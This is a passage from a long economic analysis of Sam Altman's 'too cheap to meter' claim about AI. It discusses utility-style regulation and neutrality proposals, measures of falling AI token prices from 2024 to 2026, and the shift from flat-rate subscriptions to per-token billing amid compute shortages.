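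The second and fourth readings fit Altman's words best. He wanted the price per token to become very low eventually, and expected to sell a great many tokens until then and perhaps afterwards. The third reading better describes what would make economic sense, but Altman did not propose it on stage. None of the readings justifies telling households that they will stop paying for AI.

### What a utility has to accept

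A power or water company usually has obligations that most other sellers don't. A regulator approves its prices, and it has to serve everyone in its area who asks and pays. Before cutting anyone off, it has to follow rules such as giving notice, offering a payment plan, or waiting until a cold spell is over. When Altman compared AI to electricity again in September, the columnist Ridyard (2026) replied in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that electricity comes with plenty of regulations and safety protocols.

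In the common form of price regulation, the regulator starts from what the company spends:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + rate of return × investment not yet recovered.

Suppose an AI company has invested $100 billion in data centres that last five years, with running costs of $10 billion a year and an allowed return of 8 percent. In the first year it may collect $38 billion, made up of $10 billion for running costs, $20 billion for depreciation and $8 billion for the return. If the equipment lasted 40 years, as parts of a power system do, the total would be $20.5 billion. The regulator sets the price by dividing the total by expected sales, so if customers buy less than expected, the price per token must rise. The formula protects customers from a monopolist, but it also protects investors from bad guesses about demand, which would matter a lot because chips age quickly.

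At the summit, Altman accepted none of the three obligations. He came closest when Ogunlesi asked about democratic and autocratic AI. He said AI was one of the "exceptional times" when society has a legitimate interest in a technology's effects, and that companies like his were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role". He thought the democratic process should set the rules, but he wanted the companies to have a "real voice" in it and wanted it to run faster.

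Those rules concern what people do with AI, whereas utility law mostly concerns the terms on which they get it. Altman told Ogunlesi that governments shouldn't interfere too much with prices, and he disliked central decisions about scarce compute. He said that companies and governments "need to be able to depend on companies like ours", which resembles a duty to serve. But he presented this as something customers would need, and he didn't offer them a legal right to it or mention disconnection.

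He also said people would use intelligence "for whatever they want". Power companies sell on those terms, because they rarely know or care what a customer plugs in. AI companies refuse some requests and ban some users, and Altman said in the same conversation that they should warn people about uses that could do great harm. An AI supplier with a duty to serve would therefore need many more exceptions to that duty than a water company does.

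OpenAI's 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April, proposed rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The charge at least shows where the comparison with utilities is weak, since a company can ask for large changes to society while accepting few binding rules on its own prices and service.

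Electricity companies once made a different choice and accepted regulation. In 1910 Samuel Insull, a power magnate who had learned the business from Thomas Edison, wrote that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". According to Phenomenal World (2026), he supported state regulation to keep cities from taking the companies over. But the industry then built pyramids of holding companies that escaped the states' jurisdiction and shifted risk onto small investors. The biggest collapsed in the Depression, and Congress introduced federal rules in 1935.

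AI companies can escape jurisdictions even more easily. The computer scientist Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, regards them as utilities that cross borders and so need international treaties. She wants participating governments to receive a share of the companies' income, with no single country holding a veto. She admits the plan is ambitious.

### The case for regulating AI suppliers

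Calls to treat AI as a utility predate the summit. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argued from the left that AI models share features with electric infrastructure that justify similar regulation. The usual economic argument is that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning one company could serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training is a fixed cost, so the company with the most customers can pay the least per customer. If it also learns from its customers' data, its lead grows.

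A natural monopolist can charge too much and neglect quality. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested several responses, including regulated prices, a publicly owned competitor and government financing for new entrants.

Others would leave prices alone but forbid favouritism. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose barring companies that sell access to models from unjustly discriminating between similar customers in price, speed or quality. The rule would also cover how these companies treat their own products. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent relied on Anthropic's Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which also sold its own coding agent, cut off Windsurf's access. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival.

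Anthropic's reason is understandable. Most businesses are allowed to refuse to supply a competitor, but a power company generally isn't, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that many start-ups are now in a similar position, since nearly all the companies in one leading start-up programme depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They point out that American law required railroads, and later telephone companies, to serve customers without discrimination. A neutrality rule for model providers would still let them turn away criminals and spammers.

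Such a rule would matter most when capacity is short. A supplier with spare capacity usually gains from another customer, but when it can't serve everyone it has to choose, and the easiest customers to drop are those who compete with its own products. Altman expected OpenAI to remain short of capacity unless it changed course, so his own account of the business strengthens the case for limits on how it chooses customers.

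### Whether competition is enough

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the fullest argument against utility regulation in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They accept that the world's best model is enormously expensive to train, but say that an equally good one is cheap to train six months later. Competitors can copy the leader's methods and use better algorithms, and many then give their models away. Leaders also gain little from their users' data, because models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

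Goldstein and Salib would oppose regulated prices and quality standards even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. Regulation suits an industry whose product everyone understands, such as water. Experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, so a regulator who had to specify the product would probably choose badly. They also argue that modest market power can encourage innovation, since companies won't invest if competitors take away all the profit.

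To show that large companies needn't earn monopoly profits, they imagine four AI companies in 2045 with revenue of $10 trillion each, about 15 times what Walmart or Amazon takes in today. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1 percent, like a grocery store's, so each earns $100 billion. In this world AI is cheap per unit, total spending on it is enormous, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

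A weakness of the scenario is that companies charging little more than the cost of running their models would have trouble paying for the next expensive training run. If nobody trained a new leading model, the fast followers would have nothing to copy. Goldstein and Salib's own point about market power suggests that margins would have to be higher than 1 percent, at least at the frontier.

Market data partly support them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is about the same as going from two equal-sized companies to five. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and that none of December's ten most popular models had existed in February. In the figures Ramzanali and Rajan cite,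 Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on access to models in 2025 and OpenAI had 27 percent, so if people do buy intelligence on a meter, many will buy it from OpenAI's competitors.

Other findings by Demirer and colleagues are less reassuring. Downloadable models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can supply, but downloadable models usually made up less than 30 percent of use. Sellers of closed models almost never changed a model's price after launch. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. So competition is real, but many customers don't take advantage of it, perhaps because they trust the better-known companies more or because the cheaper models are worse in ways that tests miss.

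Ramzanali and Rajan also say that if leadership keeps changing hands, the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for a few months. A start-up that loses its supplier during those months may not survive to benefit from the next leader.

People with different politics prefer competition to utility rules. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) calls robust competition the best regulation in many cases. He warns that heavy rules could protect one or two leaders from newcomers, and points to cheap Chinese models that nearly match the American ones. According to an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), downloadable models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*,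 Frazier (2026) wants the government to actively foster competition, and cites the American car market when three firms dominated it as a warning.

A downloadable model still has to run on somebody's processors, so a choice of models is little protection if compute is scarce or a few companies control it. Goldstein and Salib accept that the chip and cloud-computing markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues for regulating the cloud, partly because a failure at one large provider can disrupt essential services everywhere.

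In October, Sitaraman (2026) started from Altman's remark in *AI as a Public Utility* and asked which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools of utility law suit each. Those questions are more useful than whether AI as a whole is a utility. Regulated prices look hard to justify for models while they are improving quickly and several companies sell them. A ban on cutting off competitors is easier to defend, because a regulator wouldn't need to know what a token should cost. For compute, the answer depends on how long the shortage lasts.

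Real utilities already affect the price of AI because they supply its power. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) began from Altman's forecast that the cost of intelligence will approach the cost of electricity. If he is right, it argued, the grid will become the main limit on AI's cost, and AI companies will spend heavily to influence electricity rates and utilities' investment plans. Regulators have a duty to meet public demand for power, including demand from AI, but they needn't do it on the AI companies' terms. The minimum price of Altman's unregulated tokens would then depend partly on electricity regulators' decisions.

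## How far the price of AI has fallen, 2024 to December 2026

If "too cheap to meter" just means very cheap, how fast the price is falling matters most. In September 2026, whether it was falling at all depended on the model. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, at 2.5 times the price per token of its previous best, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a small model, GPT-6 Luna. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's own tests at about a hundredth of the cost.

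### Three ways to measure the price

The simplest measure is the list price per token, which companies publish on their websites, but it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. In July 2024 OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for its small model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. The list price of a small model has therefore fallen by a third for input and a sixth for output in more than two years, although Luna can do a great deal that GPT-4o mini could not.

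Cost at fixed capability corrects for this. A researcher picks a test and a score, then finds the cheapest model that reached the score at each date. For problems that a model sometimes fails, the sum is

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

This measure counts the extra tokens a model uses when it reasons for longer, which the list price leaves out. It assumes that someone can cheaply check whether an answer is correct, for example by running a program's tests. It also treats two models with the same score as equally good, even if one of them writes badly or fails at everything the test doesn't cover.

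The third measure is the price of the best model available. It leaves out how much the best model has improved, and it depends on what counts as best, since companies often sell a slower and more expensive version of the same model.

Two models with the same list price, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can cost very different amounts per task. OpenAI said that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 percent of the cost (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026)). The comparison comes from a competitor, and Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. But even if the true gap is much smaller, the list prices don't reflect it.

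In other cases, the difference in list price accounts for the whole difference in cost. On a programming test called DeepSWE, GPT-6 Sol scored within about a point of Claude Fable 5 and cost roughly 80 percent less per task. Sol's tokens were also 80 percent cheaper, so the two models probably used about the same number of tokens.

Price per token is easy to confuse with the total cost of a task. The AI Downside's *'Expensive AF'* (2026), a collection of users' complaints about GPT-6 Astra, quotes one who found that Astra on low effort and GPT-5.6 Sol on high effort scored the same on an intelligence index. Astra cost $7.70 per million tokens and Sol $3.08, so he concluded that Astra was about 2.5 times as expensive for the same score. But he compared only the list prices per token. A model on low effort usually writes fewer tokens than one on high effort, and if Astra needed fewer than 40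 percent as many as Sol, it was the cheaper of the two.

OpenAI claims that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one coding benchmark at about 57 percent lower cost per task, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills. Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's, so it would have used about a sixth as many tokens, if both used the same mix of input and output.

### What OpenAI has charged for its best models

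The table shows list prices per million tokens for OpenAI's leading models, excluding the "Pro" versions. The prices for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 come from UsagePricing, a price tracker, and those for GPT-5.2 come from TestingCatalog, a site that covers new AI products.

| Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
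| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price) | July 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The price fell steeply until the summer of 2025 and has mostly risen since. When Altman spoke at the summit in March, the newest model cost $15 per million output tokens. Six months later the newest cost $50, not far below o1's price. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Astra cost the same as Anthropic's best generally available models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. So OpenAI was not undercutting its main competitor.

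The "2.5 times" rise in the table is real for someone who always took the newest standard model. But it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price, and Astra was a new tier above Sol, so a customer who was happy with Sol didn't have to pay more. Someone who always bought the most expensive version would have seen the price fall. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $21 for input and $168 for output in December 2025, and OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists Astra as "GPT-6 Pro". On that comparison, output became 70 percent cheaper in nine months.

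Models below the top tier got much cheaper. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and of the mid-sized Terra by 20 percent, but left Sol's unchanged. The cuts came three weeks after the models' release, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheaper Chinese models had put more pressure on OpenAI. In September, GPT-6 Luna cut the input price by another 50 percent and the output price by 58 percent. In about eleven weeks, Luna's input price had fallen from $1 to $0.10 and its output price from $6 to $0.50.

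OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, in a process led by people, rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips and ran hundreds of experiments to speed up token generation. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip, or run in parallel, so that processors spent less time idle. The new programs helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and the experiments made token generation over 15 percent more efficient.

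Together those two gains would lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, far less than the 80 percent cut in price. OpenAI mentions other improvements, such as better routing of requests. But unless those were very large, either OpenAI had been selling Luna at a wide margin or it accepted a narrower one to compete. Price cuts are therefore only rough evidence of marginal cost.

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that the only independent measurement published at launch showed no improvement in capability over the earlier models, and a slight decline for Luna. By that measure, Sol offered the same quality at half the price, while part of Luna's saving may have come from its slightly lower capability.

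### Prices in late 2026 and what they buy

OpenAI confirmed the September prices on its price page. The table below adds the November prices and applies them to the short chat and the average agent job from earlier, with 95 percent of the job's input re-read from the cache. Like Anthropic, OpenAI charges a quarter more for storing new text in the cache than for ordinary input.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Short chat | Average agent job |
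|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | $10 | $1 | $50 | 2.2 cents | $49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 1.8 cents | $29 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 0.44 cents | $9.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 0.44 cents | $7.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.02 cents | $0.49 |

Agents mostly re-read old text, so the price of cached input affects the cost of running them more than the two main prices that headlines usually give. Sol's main prices didn't change between September and November, but the average agent job became about a quarter cheaper. Astra's main prices fell by 20 percent, and the cost of the average agent job fell by about 40 percent.

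Newsroom America reported that OpenAI found a larger saving on Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its September predecessor and cost less than a third as much to run. If those tasks use the same mix of tokens as the average job, lower prices alone would cut the cost from $49 to $29, and the new model would have to use about 44 percent fewer tokens to bring it down to a third of the original $49. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

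The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and ignores failures, which makes Luna look better than it is. A small model may need many attempts at a large programming job, or never finish it. Long jobs can also cost more than the table suggests, because OpenAI's September price list doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for very long prompts. An agent that keeps its whole history in the prompt may well incur those higher prices.

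List prices can also be temporary. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $0.75 and $3.75, is due to double in price on 1 January 2027. OpenAI, however, called its new prices permanent, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4-Pro in peak hours ($1.32 and $3.96) as at other times. Electricity and chips cost about the same at both times, so the difference must mainly reflect how busy the processors are.

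### Testing the 1,000-fold claim

Altman claimed at the summit that a hard problem cost about 1,000 times less with GPT-5.4 than with o1. He put the time between the two models at 16 months but was unsure of the dates, probably because OpenAI released o1 twice, as a preview on 12 September 2024 and in full on 5 December. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, about 18 months after the preview and 15 months after the full version. A 1,000-fold drop over 16 months implies a 178-fold drop per year, while the same drop over 15 months implies 250-fold.

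Lower list prices account for little of the fall. The input price fell sixfold, from $15 to $2.50, and the output price fell fourfold, from $60 to $15. Fourfold is the better figure because reasoning counts as output and makes up most of the bill for a hard problem with a short question. The remaining 250-fold reduction must have other causes.

Fewer reasoning tokens could hardly account for all of a thousandfold drop in cost. Suppose o1 used 50,000 output tokens on a problem, which cost $3. To solve it for a thousandth of that, or 0.3 cents, GPT-5.4 could use only 200 tokens, about half a page of text with almost no room for reasoning. That might occasionally be enough, but it can't be typical of hard problems.

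The claim is easier to defend if the cost of failed attempts is included. Suppose o1 solved the problem in only one attempt out of 25, so that a correct answer cost $75 on average. If GPT-5.4 solves it every time with 5,000 tokens, each answer costs 7.5 cents, a thousandth as much. That combines a fourfold fall in the price per token, a tenfold fall in tokens per attempt and a 25-fold fall in the number of attempts. So the claim can be true of problems that o1 rarely solved, but not in the same way of problems it usually solved at the first attempt, because there were few failures to eliminate.

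Falls of this size have happened on a benchmark with recorded costs. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on the first version of its visual puzzle test. The preview scored 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less. GPT-5.2 Pro's list price of $168 per million output tokens was nearly three times o1's, so the fall did not come from cheaper tokens.

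But the starting cost was very high because the o3 preview attempted each puzzle about a thousand times to get the high score. Much of the 390-fold fall was a one-time saving from no longer needing so many attempts.

The test results released with GPT-6 Astra can't extend this comparison back to o1. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the third version of the ARC test, at a cost of $19,000 according to Willison. No earlier model has reached that score, so there is no earlier cost to compare.

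OpenAI's broader figure for the fall in price is much lower than Altman's. In July 2026 the company said that GPT-5.6 Luna performed about as well as the leading models of a year before at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, or about 43-fold over 16 months at the same rate. Much of the fall came from a price cut announced the same day. At Luna's old price, the cost per task would have been about 30% of the earlier models', only a threefold fall.

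Altman may have meant OpenAI's own costs, which the company doesn't publish. Otherwise, the 1,000-fold figure probably describes a favourable case. It doesn't show that AI in general became 1,000 times cheaper.

### What researchers have measured

The research group Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, set several performance levels on each of six benchmarks. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that had reached each level and fitted a trend to those prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

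Altman's figure of 178-fold a year is within that range but well above the median. The steepest trends began recently and covered short periods, so they may not last. Epoch AI compared prices per token, so its figures don't account for any increase in the number of tokens newer models use.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, which includes the extra tokens. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year at the frontier in subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at downloadable models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

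These results fit Altman's usual figure, a tenfold fall in price each year for a given level of AI, much better than his 1,000-fold one. Tenfold is at the top of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, though OpenAI's July comparison suggests that prices have fallen faster since.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to build a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. Old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models, so the researchers used the overlaps between tests to place all the models on one scale of ability. The gain in efficiency directly affects the fixed cost of building a model. It affects the price of an answer indirectly, since a model that needs less training is often smaller and cheaper to run.

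Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute involved. Kaplan's account makes it less likely that the best models are expensive simply because they are very large.

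### Why old abilities get cheap and new ones don't

When only one model can do a job, its seller can charge what the job is worth to customers. Once several models can do it, customers can choose the cheapest, and the price moves towards the cost of running the model. This can happen quickly. Less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a model that performed nearly as well in programming and professional work at a fifth of the price per token.

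Downloadable models speed up the fall in prices, because any company with processors can run them and compete on price. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. It completed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Allowing for its extra failures, a completed task costs about an eighth as much with Ergo, though this doesn't help someone who needs a task it can't do.

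The seller of a new model also has to pay for the research behind it. Kaplan's account suggests that much of the progress comes from finding better methods, and he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for that too. The failed experiments are a fixed cost, like the final training run. The seller can recover that cost most easily while the model has few rivals, and a competitor who learns the method later doesn't have to repeat all the experiments.

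Finally, customers can get better answers by paying for more tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". When tokens get cheaper, someone with a valuable problem can spend the same amount and let the model work longer. The most expensive answers may therefore never become cheap, even if the price per token keeps falling.

High prices for top models aren't necessarily bad for customers. OpenAI argued in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model needed fewer tokens and retries, and so cost less per finished task. One user quoted by The AI Downside said that such a model pays for itself if it catches one or two mistakes that would have cost a business a lot. Another replied, in effect, that a higher price is justified only if the model catches bugs that the cheaper one misses, and that nobody tests this.

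Customers' purchases are also evidence against the most flattering comparisons. OpenAI said in July that Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at nearly 99 percent lower cost per task. If that test measured everything customers care about, few of them would have kept paying Anthropic 50 times as much per input token. Some may have stayed out of habit, but others presumably found Fable better at things the test didn't measure.

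### Which price would have to fall

If a meter costs $2 a month, as in the earlier example, whether it is worth having depends on the model. A subscriber who sends 100 more short chats because they are free wastes at most about one cent on GPT-6 Luna. Ten extra agent jobs of average size waste at most about $2.50 on Luna and $146 on GPT-6.2 Astra. So chats on Luna are already too cheap to meter, as long as processors are available to answer them, and its agent jobs nearly are. Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, said in OpenAI's July announcement that Luna was the nearest the company had come to "intelligence too cheap to meter". Luna's price has halved again since then.

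For someone with a fixed need, such as summarising letters or answering routine customer questions, the right measure is the cost of a given level of capability, and that is falling fast enough to fit Altman's promise. If it keeps falling 17-fold a year, an agent job that costs $29 on GPT-6.2 Astra will cost about $1.70 in late 2027 and 10 cents a year later.

Other needs grow as the models improve. A company defending its computers has to keep up with attackers who use the newest models, and a lawyer may not want to rely on last year's model if the other side has this year's. For them, the price of the best model matters, and that price per token more than tripled between March and September 2026. Altman's promise of "geniuses, as many as they need" is eventually achievable if it means models as good as today's best. For the promise to cover the best models available at the time, their price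 would have to start falling too, or people would have to stop wanting the improvements.

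## Bills, shortages and changes in billing, April to December 2026

In April 2026, a month after Altman spoke in Washington, AI companies began moving people who ran agents all day off cheap flat rates. Anthropic stopped covering outside agents, such as OpenClaw, under its monthly subscriptions. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude but had to pay by the token or buy extra credits. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex*, such agents could use tokens worth more than the $20 or $200 a month that the subscriber paid.

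OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and he said that OpenAI was less restrictive. But OpenAI was steering heavy users towards more expensive plans. On 9 April it introduced a $100 plan with five times the Codex usage of its $20 plan, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) reported. Codex had three million weekly users by then, five times as many as three months earlier. On the same day OpenAI "rebalanced" the $20 plan to allow more sessions across the week but fewer long ones in a day, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026).

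Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) reports that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, had raised the idea of dropping unlimited plans, which he compared to "unlimited electricity".

### GitHub Copilot moves to tokens

GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores programmers' code, made the clearest break with flat rates. Subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, had received a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost them the same as an agent's work over several hours. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the growing cost and could no longer sustain this, and that all plans would charge by the token from 1 June. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post, quotes the journalist Ed Zitron, who described leaked documents according to which the weekly cost of running Copilot was nearly twice its January level.

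Prices stayed the same, but each plan now came with a sum of credit:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credit included | Credit, June to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

Input, output and cached tokens use up credit at each model's list price for developers. Users who ran out of requests under the old system could carry on with a cheaper model, but now the work stops unless they or their employer pays for more. A firm can pool its employees' credit and set a budget for each of them. Annual subscribers kept the old system until their plans ran out, though GitHub raised the number of requests that some models used.

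A $10 plan with $10 of credit is in effect a prepaid meter. At OpenAI's November list prices, $10 would pay for more than 550 short chats with GPT-6.2 Astra, but only about a third of an average agent job. GitHub left only the short completions that Copilot suggests while a programmer types unmetered, which is consistent with the test for a meter.

GitHub (2026) was still not accepting new individual subscribers when it began charging by the token, and it said it might limit how much extra credit an individual could buy. It had paused new subscriptions to keep the service reliable, so the new billing had not yet brought demand into line with what GitHub could serve.

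### What flat rates had been hiding

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured what a subscription was worth by running long coding jobs until it reached the plan's usage limits. In the results quoted in *AI's Affordability Crisis*, a $200 monthly plan bought tokens with a list price of $8,000 from Anthropic or $14,000 from OpenAI.

The companies' costs were lower than that. SemiAnalysis assumed that list prices were four times the cost of generating the tokens, an assumption the blog post calls implausible. On that assumption, a subscriber who used the whole allowance cost Anthropic $2,000 a month and OpenAI $3,500. The $200 fee therefore covered the cost only if the subscriber used no more than 10 percent of the allowance at Anthropic, or about 6 percent at OpenAI. Flat rates can cover the cost of a few people who use their whole allowance if the others use little, but agents make such light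 use less likely.

Anthropic moved one small company from per-user to token pricing in May, and the company's chief executive told reporters that spending rose sevenfold on the first day. He added that paying by the user "shelters you". The company can hardly have changed its habits overnight, so most of the rise must have come from the new pricing.

### "A huge issue"

In June, Altman said at OpenAI's Intelligence at Work event that cost "never came up" at the beginning of the year but had become "a huge issue". Customers were telling him they had spent their whole 2026 budget in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* reported that cost had become the second most common concern he heard, after the wish for simpler ways of working with AI.

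Some of this spending was wasteful by the customers' own account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said he would be "deeply alarmed" if his engineers didn't use tokens worth at least half their salaries. The founder of Swan AI boasted of a $113,000 bill for a team of four. Amazon employees admitted giving agents unnecessary work to keep their places on an internal ranking of AI use. Charging by the token doesn't discourage this, because the person using the tokens doesn't pay for them. New York's water meters had the same weakness in apartment buildings. GitHub's budgets for individual employees are one remedy.

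Altman also said that six and a half years earlier, OpenAI's heaviest user had used about 100,000 tokens a month. By June 2026, he said, the heaviest user at OpenAI was using about 100 billion a month, and to his embarrassment, someone elsewhere used even more. The increase from 100,000 to 100 billion is a millionfold, or about 8.4-fold a year.

Tom's Hardware reported that Steinberger's team had spent $1.3 million in a month on 603 billion tokens, or about $2.16 per million. At that rate, 100 billion tokens would cost about $216,000.

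Altman pointed out that 100,000 tokens a month was now the average for everyone on Earth, and suggested that the average might one day reach 100 billion. For that to cost each person $20 a month, the price per token would have to fall about 11,000-fold from the rate Steinberger's team paid. Altman had claimed that the price of a given level of AI fell tenfold each year, and at that rate this would take about four years. But the rise from 100,000 to 100 billion is weak evidence of how much ordinary people will want, because it tracks the heaviest user, who is by definition unusual, and because there was much less that anyone could usefully do with a language model in 2019 or 2020.

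### How long the shortage may last

Altman expected the next phase to be AI that runs all the time without waiting for instructions, which would put more pressure on supply. In a talk at Stanford reported in June, he said there was a huge shortage of compute and that demand might keep growing faster than new hardware arrived. 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* reports that he repeated the comparison with cheap energy he had made to Cowen, and said each person might run ten or even a hundred personal agents once they work well. Asked what he would study if he were a student now, Altman chose how to make inference cheaper and more plentiful.

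At Stanford he again compared intelligence to electricity, but he imagined people buying it differently, perhaps through something like an "OpenAI subscription" that would connect all their devices and keep agents working in the background. Heavy use of this kind had just made flat rates very expensive to offer, so a flat-rate subscription would need strict limits or very cheap agents.

In an interview released on 26 July, Altman said the two main limits on abundant intelligence were transistors first and then power. Nine months earlier, he had told Cowen that the obstacle was electricity. In the July interview, he also admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much compute it would need, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*.

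He also said OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video app, to put more compute and staff into coding agents. In 2025 he had thought users might have to pay for each video, but closing the app was a much more drastic way to ration compute.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said there were "just not enough tokens available" and that OpenAI still wouldn't have enough compute in 2026, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*.

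Epoch AI's figures from the autumn give some idea of whether supply can catch up. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), it estimated how much agent work all AI chips sold to date could do. That capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit agents better, but Epoch AI expected the growth to slow.

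Better software also lets the same chips do more. Roughly,

growth in the work that AI can do = growth in computing capacity × growth in efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the work that AI can do would grow almost 14-fold a year if capacity grew 4.6-fold, and 7.5-fold if capacity grew 2.5-fold. If total demand grew as fast as the heaviest user's consumption, 8.4-fold a year, supply would catch up in the first case and fall slightly behind in the second.

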